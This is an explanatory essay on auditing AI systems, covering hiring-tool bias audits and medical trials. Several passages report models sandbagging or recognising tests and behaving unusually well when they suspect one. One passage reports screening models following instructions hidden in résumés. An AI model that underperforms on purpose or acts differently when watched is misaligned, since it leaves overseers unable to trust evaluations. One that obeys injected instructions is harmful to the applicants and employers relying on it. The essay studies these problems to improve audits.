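An auditor who elicits a model's abilities poorly will report that an ability is missing when the model has it, and the score alone won't reveal the mistake. The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra are hard to interpret for this reason. OpenAI's tests for its High level of biological risk showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while two outside testers, Sequitur Research and SecureBio, found large improvements and mixed results, respectively. Mowshowitz suspects that the model was sandbagging, or performing below its real ability because it detected a test. That is a guess, and the tests may have measured different skills. Briefly training the model further on the task would be a better check. If its score jumps, it probably already had the ability.

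Questions that appeared in the training data cause the opposite error, since the model may be recalling an answer instead of working it out. Auditors therefore use questions that the model can't have seen. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their prompts. Turner reports that, for a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that were not yet public from seven academics and asked the model to estimate whether each experiment would support a hypothesis. Keeping the results secret is useful, but 21 are too few to distinguish two models of similar ability.

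Models recognizing tests is a harder problem to deal with. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in 2025 evaluations, Anthropic's model said it was being tested or refused to answer in about 13% of cases, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic found patterns of activity inside the network linked to concepts such as fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed those patterns, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

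That experiment is the best reason to think that recognition changes results and doesn't merely accompany good behaviour. It is also partly reassuring, because the model with the patterns suppressed still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognition accounted for part of the improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which signs of a test make the model draw more on its ethical training, but said it could not rule out that recognition was partly responsible for the low rates of deception it measured.

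Models have since become more likely to recognize that they are being evaluated. Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of recognition in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's November card records more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. These figures are based mostly on what the model writes down, so the true rates may be higher.

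An auditor can report results separately for samples with and without signs that the model recognised the test. The comparison is imperfect, because the tests a model recognises may differ in other ways from the ones it doesn't. More realistic tests also help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated traffic from the company's own coding agent, which should contain fewer clues that it is a test than an invented scenario would. Because models recognise tests this often, an auditor should not present good behaviour in obvious tests as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

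### Access and the right to publish

Several of these checks, such as suppressing the internal signs of recognition, cannot be done through an API. According to Mökander and colleagues, a model auditor needs the same access to the technical system as its developer has, including the ability to change the weights and review the training methods and objectives.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This subjected each company's models to tests that their own developer had not designed. But the two companies were competitors, and they ran the tests after the models had been publicly released.

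In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it had given six members of METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

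Placing METR's staff at Anthropic is a real improvement on testing through an API, but comparing them to bank examiners overstates their position, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. The limits on publication matter most when a finding is urgent. If a report is delayed by some weeks, the version it describes could be replaced before the report comes out, and a vendor reading a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passage concerned its own use. Assessors could reduce the problem by marking every redaction and stating how long the company held the report back.

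Auditors without such access can still check some of a provider's figures with little work of their own. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out how little an auditor has to test when the provider does most of the work and the auditor doesn't trust it. For example, a provider might claim that its model gives acceptable answers to 90% of one kind of question. The provider scores the model on 2,400 questions, enough to estimate the average to within about two points, and hands over every score. The auditor picks 150 of the questions at random and scores them again. If the provider had inflated the average by two points, at least 48 of the 2,400 scores would be false, and the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. In general, the work needed to detect an exaggeration of size g grows with 1/g² for the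 provider but only with 1/g for the auditor.

The provider must freeze the model before anyone knows the questions, and Couteau and colleagues suggest using a lottery result to generate them afterwards. The method saves the most work with synthetic questions, but the guarantee then covers only synthetic questions. If the auditor wants questions from real users, it has to gather the full 2,400 itself. Disagreement between scorers reduces the margin by twice the disagreement rate, so if the two sides' human judges honestly differ on 1% of answers, the auditor can't detect an exaggeration of two points. The method checks averages, such as accuracy, error rates for different groups or the share of harmful answers, so it can't rule out that some scaffold would bring out a dangerous ability.

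## How to audit an application

To learn whether its hiring is fair, the employer in the hiring case needs an audit of the screening tool as its recruiters use it. Even a thorough audit of the language model would only identify likely weak points. Suppose the employer is in New York City, and 200 men and 200 women have applied for its customer-service jobs. The employer and its figures are hypothetical, but the laws and studies are real.

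### What is running and what it is for

The auditor first records the deployed configuration in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The vendor supplies the model version, its reasoning setting, the full text of the instructions and the program that turns PDFs into text. The employer supplies the job advert, the score at which recruiters stop reading, and the names of the people who can waive a requirement. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) treat readiness for use as a property of this whole configuration, and would reassess it whenever the model, prompts, screening rules or permissions change. A vendor that won't disclose its instructions can at least give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the file.

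The auditor then asks whether the purpose is lawful and whether the model provider supports it. How recruiters use the tool matters more here than how the vendor describes it. These recruiters stop at a score of 70, so nobody opens the CVs below that. If the provider's terms forbid rejecting people without human review, the employer is breaking them, however accurate the scores are.

According to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026), US discrimination law protects job applicants whom software rejects before a person reviews the application, even though the federal agency that enforces the law removed its AI guidance in 2025. Some states go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The auditor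 should therefore ask for every field that reaches the model, including the home address on the CV.

New York City's bias-audit rule, Local Law 144, has been in force since July 2023 and requires a new audit every year. Whether it covers a particular tool depends partly on how recruiters use it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters never read CVs that score below 70 almost certainly meets that test. If they read all 400 CVs and treated the score as one of several considerations, the same software might fall outside the law.

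### Real applicants and real adverts

Where privacy rules allow, the auditor should draw test CVs from the employer's own applicants, including the scanned pages, odd layouts and career breaks that invented CVs tend to lack. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, who work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, took this approach in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). They used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, along with the race and sex that candidates had declared. Software removed names and other personal details before any model processed the CVs.

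Even so, the nine general-purpose models favoured some racial groups. Members of the lowest-scoring group reached the median score at between 64% and 81% of the rate for the highest-scoring group. For Eightfold's own product, the figure was 96%. The company had an interest in that comparison, and the general-purpose models it tested are now old. The gaps may reflect real differences in experience, or details that correlate with race, such as the name of a college. A test using invented CVs with identical qualifications could not have revealed either cause.

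The job advert is an input too, because the tool sends it to the model with every CV. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. They wrote 40 adverts, half in competitive language ("decisive", "dominant") and half in cooperative language ("supportive"). Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive adverts and 7.53 for the cooperative ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not statistically significant.

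The researchers describe this as a penalty for women. But applicants compete with others who answered the same advert, and for the competitive adverts women scored only 0.13 points lower than men. A second experiment, with 20 pairs of adverts that shared a job title, shows a similar pattern for race. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" cut Black candidates' average score from 8.45 to 6.25 and White candidates' from 7.16 to 6.16. Black candidates' average fell more than twice as far but was still slightly higher. Only one model, Mistral, scored non-White candidates clearly below White candidates.

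The candidates in these experiments had only a label for sex or race and no work history, and the models were suggesting jobs to people, not screening applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi accept that this probably inflated the effects. An auditor can't apply these numbers to a tool that reads full CVs, but can use the method by running the same CVs against two wordings of the employer's advert.

### What to measure

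A paired test shows whether one detail, such as the name, changes the decision. An impact ratio compares how often real applicants from different groups get through, whatever the reason. A vendor's rule about gaps in employment could pass a paired test on names and still produce a bad impact ratio, so the auditor needs both.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a paired test to measure how much the form of the question matters. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each field had 12 basic applications, which appeared under 40 names chosen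 to signal race and sex. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates.

The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 of a place. In lending and triage, their results were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one reported in the aid benchmark.

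The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. Candidates listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of any demographic cue was 0.049. The difference is within the margin of error, so the data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that an audit's verdict depends more on how the audit is built than on bias. Rewording the instructions had no measurable effect.

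Their checks on their own method are worth copying. They planted artificial gaps in the rankings to test their analysis, which measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. They also found that a test can be too obvious. Given four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equal every time, and usually described the request as a fairness test when asked about it. An auditor can't learn from these ties how the model treats applicants who differ. One reworded prompt seemed to disadvantage Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared similar applications, the effect was 0.01.

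An auditor who sends name-swapped CVs straight to a model has not audited the application, because no recruiter uses the model that way. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic company details in a prompt can bring out bias that does not appear with a bare prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used prompts of a few lines, say that their results do not certify any deployed system. To audit the application, the auditor can submit the paired CVs as PDFs through the tool itself and record the scores that recruiters would see.

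The tool must also recognise a good candidate. Roy and colleagues used 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India, grouped into sets in which the résumés differed by up to three qualifications. Four open-weight models each judged every résumé 20 times, for 16,800 evaluations in total. The researchers compared six kinds of answer: yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four.

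Scores out of 100 were the most sensitive to changes in qualifications. Removing three required skills from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, yet the model shortlisted every version when it had to answer yes or no. But the same score could mean different things for different models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the vendor changed models, the employer's cutoff of 70 could become much stricter or looser.

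In comparisons of two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran measured the opposite effect, an advantage for first place, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction. A tool that compares candidates needs to be tested on every pair in both orders.

Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores between résumés with surnames linked to India's disadvantaged castes and tribes and those with other surnames. Otherwise identical résumés sometimes received very different scores, such as 55 and 78, but the gaps went in both directions. Before calling such a gap bias, the auditor should score the same résumé many times to see how much its score varies. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*,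 recommend reporting this noise floor beside every difference between groups. In their audit of 24 model configurations, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients in the larger of two studies remained significant after correction. The choice of configuration mattered far more, with the same reference patient receiving the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

The auditor should also try to manipulate the tool. Without protection, three of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested frequently followed instructions hidden in a résumé. Warning the model and marking the résumé text as untrusted greatly reduced this for two of them, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the hidden instructions. Staff can also manipulate the tool, and requests from unauthorised users to waive a requirement succeeded 65% of the time when the prompt had no permission rules and about 6% when it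 did.

### The impact ratio, worked through

Suppose recruiters who stop at a score of 70 have selected 60 of the 200 men and 45 of the 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher:

0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US hiring regulation, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The employer's ratio is below the mark, but 400 applicants are not many. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

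√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.225 × 0.775 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.044

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 7.5 ± 8.6 points, which is about −1 to 16. The data are therefore compatible with no difference and with a very large one. Selecting three more women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80. With this many applicants, a tool that selected both groups at the same underlying rate would still produce a ratio below 0.80 about 18% of the time.

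The next table shows how the uncertainty would shrink if the two selection rates stayed the same. Its last column uses the same method as Anzenberg and colleagues, the Katz method, which calculates the interval on the logarithm of the ratio.

| Applicants per group | 95% interval for the difference, in points | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.1 to 16.1 | 0.54 to 1.05 |
| 540 | 2.3 to 12.7 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
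| 2,000 | 4.8 to 10.2 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 to 8.7 | 0.72 to 0.79 |

An auditor with 400 applicants should treat the ratio as a warning that needs following up. The best single estimate is that women get through at three-quarters of the men's rate, so the result doesn't clear the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool disadvantages women either. The auditor should report the ratio and both intervals, and state what evidence would settle the matter. One way is to wait for more applicants, but establishing that the true ratio is below 0.80 would take more than 5,000 people in each group.

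A quicker way is to test a suspected cause, such as the vendor's rule about gaps in employment, by rescoring the same 400 CVs without it. Suppose 11 women who had missed the cutoff now reach it and 2 who had reached it now miss it. If the rule made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This test is more sensitive than the comparison between men and women because it compares each woman's two scores. If 54 women and 61 men now pass, the ratio rises to 0.89. The employer then has to decide whether the rule helps it find better staff, which also matters in law. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that an employer may have to show that a tool with a discriminatory effect is related to the job, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need.

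A ratio above 0.80 does not guarantee equal treatment either. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool selects 30% of the men and 27% of the women, the ratio is 0.90, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 to 4.3 points. At the men's rate, the tool would have selected about 300 more women.

The cutoff also affects the ratio. For tools that produce scores, audits under Local Law 144 count the share of each group that scores above the median. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the ratio at the median is 0.85. At a cutoff that 6.7% of the higher-scoring group reach, it is 0.67. The auditor should calculate the ratio at the cutoff recruiters actually use, separately for each job, and report how many applicants declined to give their race or sex.

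Local Law 144 requires less than this. Its audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, which is why *Null Compliance* (2024) calls them disparate impact audits instead of bias audits. An employer could comply without learning anything about bias by age or disability. Under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's system "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. An audit summary on a company's website is therefore weak evidence that the audit was sound. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This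 in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money, more staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement.

### Testing with the recruiters

Recruiters may correct a hiring tool's mistakes or adopt them, and an auditor who tests only the software can't tell which they do. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. Even when the AI was moderately biased, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Having a recruiter approve every decision is therefore weak protection unless the auditor has seen that recruiter disagree with the tool.

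To check whether recruiters catch an application's scoring errors, the auditor can plant some. The auditor gives high scores to 20 weak candidates in a normal batch, which the recruiters review on their usual screen. If they reject 12 of the 20, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, so a useful test needs more errors and several recruiters. Recruiters who know about the test may be more careful than usual.

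Planted errors can't reveal strong candidates whom the tool scored too low, because recruiters never open those CVs and the records don't show the mistakes. To estimate how many there are, the auditor can draw 50 CVs at random from the 295 that scored below 70, remove the scores and ask recruiters to judge them. If they would have interviewed 5 of the 50, the tool probably hid about 30 good candidates, though the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 64.

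Some recruiters should also judge a batch of applications without the tool. Human screening has its own biases, so an employer that knows only the tool's error rate can't tell whether switching the tool off would make hiring fairer.

### Setting limits in advance

An auditor who sets the limits after seeing the results will be tempted to set them where the tool passes. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test and the smallest gap worth excluding before they analysed the data that would decide the matter. The employer and auditor should likewise agree on limits, and on what happens if the tool misses one, before the first CV goes through. Reasonable starting points for the customer-service jobs might be:

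| Test | Limit | If the tool misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Same CV under a man's and a woman's name | The whole 95% interval for the gap lies within 3 points | Vendor changes the instructions or the model, and the auditor retests |
| Impact ratio at the real cutoff | At least 0.80, with no gap whose interval excludes zero | Auditor tests each rule that might cause the gap |
| Required qualification removed | Score falls in at least 95% of cases | Employer stops using a fixed cutoff |
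| Instructions hidden in a CV | No successes in 300 attempts | Vendor adds protection before launch |
| Planted errors in scores | Recruiters catch at least 80% | Employer hides the scores until recruiters have read the CV |

The first limit requires the auditor to show that any gap is small, so a test with few pairs can't pass just because it finds no significant gap. The auditor needs at least 210 pairs if changing the name flips 5% of decisions, and at least 850 if it flips 20%. The fourth limit can't guarantee that attempts never succeed, since 300 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of 1%.

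### After launch, and after every change

The vendor should log the model version with every score. The employer should recalculate the impact ratio as applicants accumulate and track how often recruiters overrule the tool. A falling rate may mean that the tool has improved or that recruiters have stopped checking its scores.

Small edits to a prompt can have large effects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested ordinary additions to prompts for two small models. Stricter format instructions improved data extraction from text, but appending generic rules to the user's prompt cut one model's score on answering from supplied documents with proper citations from 26 out of 30 to 9. The experiment was too small to predict what a larger model would do, but it gives vendors good reason to rerun their tests after changing a sentence in a prompt.

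Commey notes that providers also change models without clearly saying so. Kirgis and colleagues saw behaviour reverse within two months at an unchanged API endpoint. An employer that audits once a year, as Local Law 144 requires, could spend most of that year using a tool that nobody has tested. The vendor can ask its provider for a fixed version and advance notice of its retirement, then run the old and new models side by side on recent CVs before switching.

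If the vendor can't get a version of the model that won't change, it needs a way to detect changes. Commey suggests a standard set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. The vendor could also run 100 CVs through the tool every night. If an unchanged tool normally gives a different decision on about 2 of them, 10 different decisions in one night are very unlikely to be chance. That result should trigger the full paired test and a fresh check of the cutoff, because 100 CVs are far too few to show whether women now fare worse than men.

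Nobody had audited the configuration the tool used to score applicants between the update and the alarm, so recruiters should read the rejected CVs from that period themselves.

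## What a model result says about an application

Testing a tool with real CVs and recruiters takes a lot of work, and a vendor may hope to avoid some of it by relying on tests that others have already run on the model. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the vendor wants to conclude. If it is choosing between two models, the one that did better in the published tests must also do better inside its tool. Predicting how often the tool will fail requires the failure rate itself to stay the same, which is a much stronger requirement. The vendor can't assume that either requirement is met, because behaviour also depends on the scaffold and the context. Several research groups have tried to measure how useful model tests are in practice, mostly in hiring and medicine.

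### Choosing the least biased model

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, ranked seven models by gender bias using two sets of tests and checked whether the rankings agreed. The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The first set of tests was abstract. For example, the model continued a phrase such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probability of a male next word ("he") with that of a female one ("she"). The second set asked for text a customer might want: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, or a reading exercise for someone learning English. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per task and counted how many were about men.

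Three scores measured bias. Neutrality is the average gap between texts about men and texts about women across occupations, regardless of direction. Skew is the average lead of texts about men, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stereotype is the average lead of texts about the occupation's majority sex. A model that wrote only about men in the 20 male-majority occupations and only about women in the 20 female-majority occupations would score 1, the worst possible, for neutrality and stereotype, but 0 for skew. A model that wrote only about men in every occupation would score 1 for neutrality and skew, and 0 for stereotype.

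Someone using the abstract tests to choose the least biased of the three Llama-2 models would have picked the middle size every time. That model was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and measure, while picking at random would have been right in about three.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in a longer version of *Bias in Language Models*, calculated rank correlations between the abstract tests and the realistic tasks. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The nine correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. Among all seven models, the one that did best on an abstract test was never the one that did best on the realistic task.

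Seven models are too few to settle the matter. With that number, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so any of the nine comparisons could have missed a moderate relationship. Someone choosing at random would also miss the best model in all nine comparisons about a quarter of the time. For skew and stereotype, the study oddly counted the lowest score as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote almost entirely about women could rank as the least biased on skew. The study is good evidence that abstract tests don't rank models reliably, but only weak evidence that they are useless.

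Results on one realistic task hardly predicted results on another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may write unbalanced English exercises. Evidence from one application is therefore a poor substitute for evidence from another, even if both use the same model.

### A clean result from a short test

Instead of ranking models, many employers will see one reassuring result for the model they already use and want to know whether it holds for them.

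In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a kind of test that had previously given reassuring results. They gave models 111 real CVs from IT workers under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, told the models not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

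They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The researchers' headline figure is a gap of up to 12 points, but the gap reached 15 with some combinations of model, company details and anti-discrimination wording. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected the diversity language on Meta's careers page, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they removed it, so the cause is still unknown.

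The added details also interacted. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before they answered, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For Claude, the returning gap could partly reflect a change of model. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the stricter instruction, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition. They used the same GPT-4o and Gemini models in both conditions.

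An auditor who relied on the models' written reasons would have missed the bias. In one condition, changing the name or another demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

The tests usually left out a job description, which any real screening tool would include, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Vohra and Ravikiran got reassuring results from newer models, but they used short prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with short prompts. The newer results therefore don't show whether those models would stay fair with a full company prompt.

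### Repairing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks put instructions against discrimination in the prompt, which is part of the scaffold, but the instructions stopped working when other parts of the prompt changed. They then tried changing what happens inside the open-weight models.

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the models on synthetic examples about people of different races and sexes and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, suitably scaled, gives a direction u along which the model separates them. The midpoint between the groups along that direction is b. While the model reads a CV, the method replaces each activation v with

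v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u. Suppose the average for Black candidates lies at 2 and the average for White candidates at 6, so that b is 4. The method moves a CV at 5.5 back to 4 and a CV at 2.3 forward to 4. It leaves everything that doesn't lie along u alone. Every candidate then has the same value in that direction, so the model can't use it to treat them differently.

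The gaps in interview rates fell below 1 point in most conditions and below 2.5 points in all of them. The change also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. That test compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. The models lost some general ability, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B had the largest drop.

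This favours repairing the model rather than the prompt. A prompt instruction has to work in every company's prompt, and this one didn't, whereas the internal change worked in every context the researchers tried. But they needed the realistic prompts to discover the bias and check the repair. Even when a fault appears only in tests of the application, an auditor may be right to recommend changing the model.

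A vendor that rents a model through an API can't make this kind of change, so it would have to ask the provider or switch to downloaded weights. The repair also covers only the attributes that someone thought to include. Karvonen and Marks worked with two races and two sexes, so their results don't show whether the repaired models treated older or disabled applicants fairly.

### One safeguard, three models

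A provider might publish evidence that a safeguard works, and a vendor might copy the safeguard into a tool built on another model. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a reason to test it again on that model.

To find out what current benchmarks measure, two trained coders read the documentation of 16 widely used benchmarks and scored each from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of how a system deals with its user, such as whether it asks about an unclear request. The coders agreed on 120 of 128 scores. None of the benchmarks gave credit for helping the user check an answer, for example by stating the assumptions behind it. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools and must follow a company's policies, gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model does the work.

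This shows that the benchmarks contain no direct evidence about those two properties. Benchmark scores might still predict them, as a pupil's maths marks may predict their physics marks. The coders examined only the scoring rules, not how any model behaved.

The researchers then ran an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions, 12 of which left out information the model needed. It answered each question under four scaffolds, which made 180 conversations in all. One scaffold was a plain chatbot. Another told the model to ask for missing information before answering, and another told it to propose a plan and wait for approval. The last told it to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders who didn't know which scaffold produced which conversation scored them from 0 to 2.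 These are the average scores for helping the user check the answer, on the 12 incomplete questions:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Asks first | Proposes a plan | Told to help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude got full marks on all 12 questions when it had the instructions for checking, but the same instructions didn't change GPT-4o's average. A vendor that developed them on Claude and later switched to GPT-4o to save money would have lost the whole benefit. Llama did best with no instructions, though the differences in its scores across scaffolds could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Someone choosing a model for this job would have picked Llama after testing only the plain chatbots, but Claude after testing the finished product.

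Each number is based on only 12 answers, and the scores measure whether an answer contains aids to checking, not whether anyone uses them. The result for GPT-4o may also depend on details of the set-up. To explain their scaffolds, Vishwarupe and colleagues print a sample conversation, not taken from the experiment, in which GPT-4o follows the checking instructions perfectly and earns a 2. In the experiment, GPT-4o averaged 0.33 over 12 answers, so at most two of them can have scored a 2. It is safer to say that the safeguard didn't work on GPT-4o in this set-up than that GPT-4o can't use it.

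The experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues shows that how well a safeguard works depends on the model it is used with. They conclude that the gap they found "cannot be closed at the model level", but their table suggests that a company could have closed it by keeping the checking instructions and replacing GPT-4o with Claude.

### The same model in different hands

Context also matters. The best evidence comes from medicine because researchers there have randomly assigned people to work with or without a model.

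*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same cases on its own, with a prompt they had refined in advance. It had a median score of 92% and beat the doctors without GPT-4 by an estimated 16 points (2 to 30).

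An auditor with only the model's result would have expected a large improvement in diagnosis. The doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations and that the interval still allows for a modest benefit.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, followed up on the first explanation by redesigning how doctors used the model. They built a version of GPT-4 with its own instructions. Doctors pasted in the whole case, and the model produced its own diagnosis and could list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. One group of doctors saw the model's answer first, while the other wrote their own answers and then revised them. The 70 doctors worked on the same six cases as in the earlier trial, with the same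 scoring scheme.

| Who used GPT-4, and how | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues: doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% to 90% |
| Everett and colleagues: model answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% to 90% |

In the earlier trial, GPT-4 beat the control group by 16 points, and doctors gained about an eighth of that. With the new workflow, they gained about 47% to 83% of the corresponding gap, depending on the group and on which figure for GPT-4 alone is right. Everett and colleagues give 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract.

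The table makes the comparison look more reliable than it is. The two trials took place a year apart with different doctors, so nobody randomised the choice between the old workflow and the new one. The later trial also had no separate control group. Its 75% comes from the first answers of doctors who later revised them, and some people improve an answer just by looking at it again. Still, both trials used GPT-4, and the gains were large enough to make the workflow a plausible cause.

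The doctors also affected the model. Everett and colleagues told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but noticed signs that its analysis was influenced by that answer. A test of the model alone could not have revealed this, because such a test includes no doctor's answer.

How the model presents its help matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians' accuracy varied with the format of the explanations they received, even though all the explanations came from the same model, GPT-4.

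The gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help may be even wider for members of the public. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to decide what to do in medical scenarios, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to list the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used other sources. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in at most about a third, no better than the control group.

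Other trials found clear benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors deciding how to treat and manage patients, those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without it, even though they used the ordinary chatbot. The gain was much larger in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where 68 students put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero.

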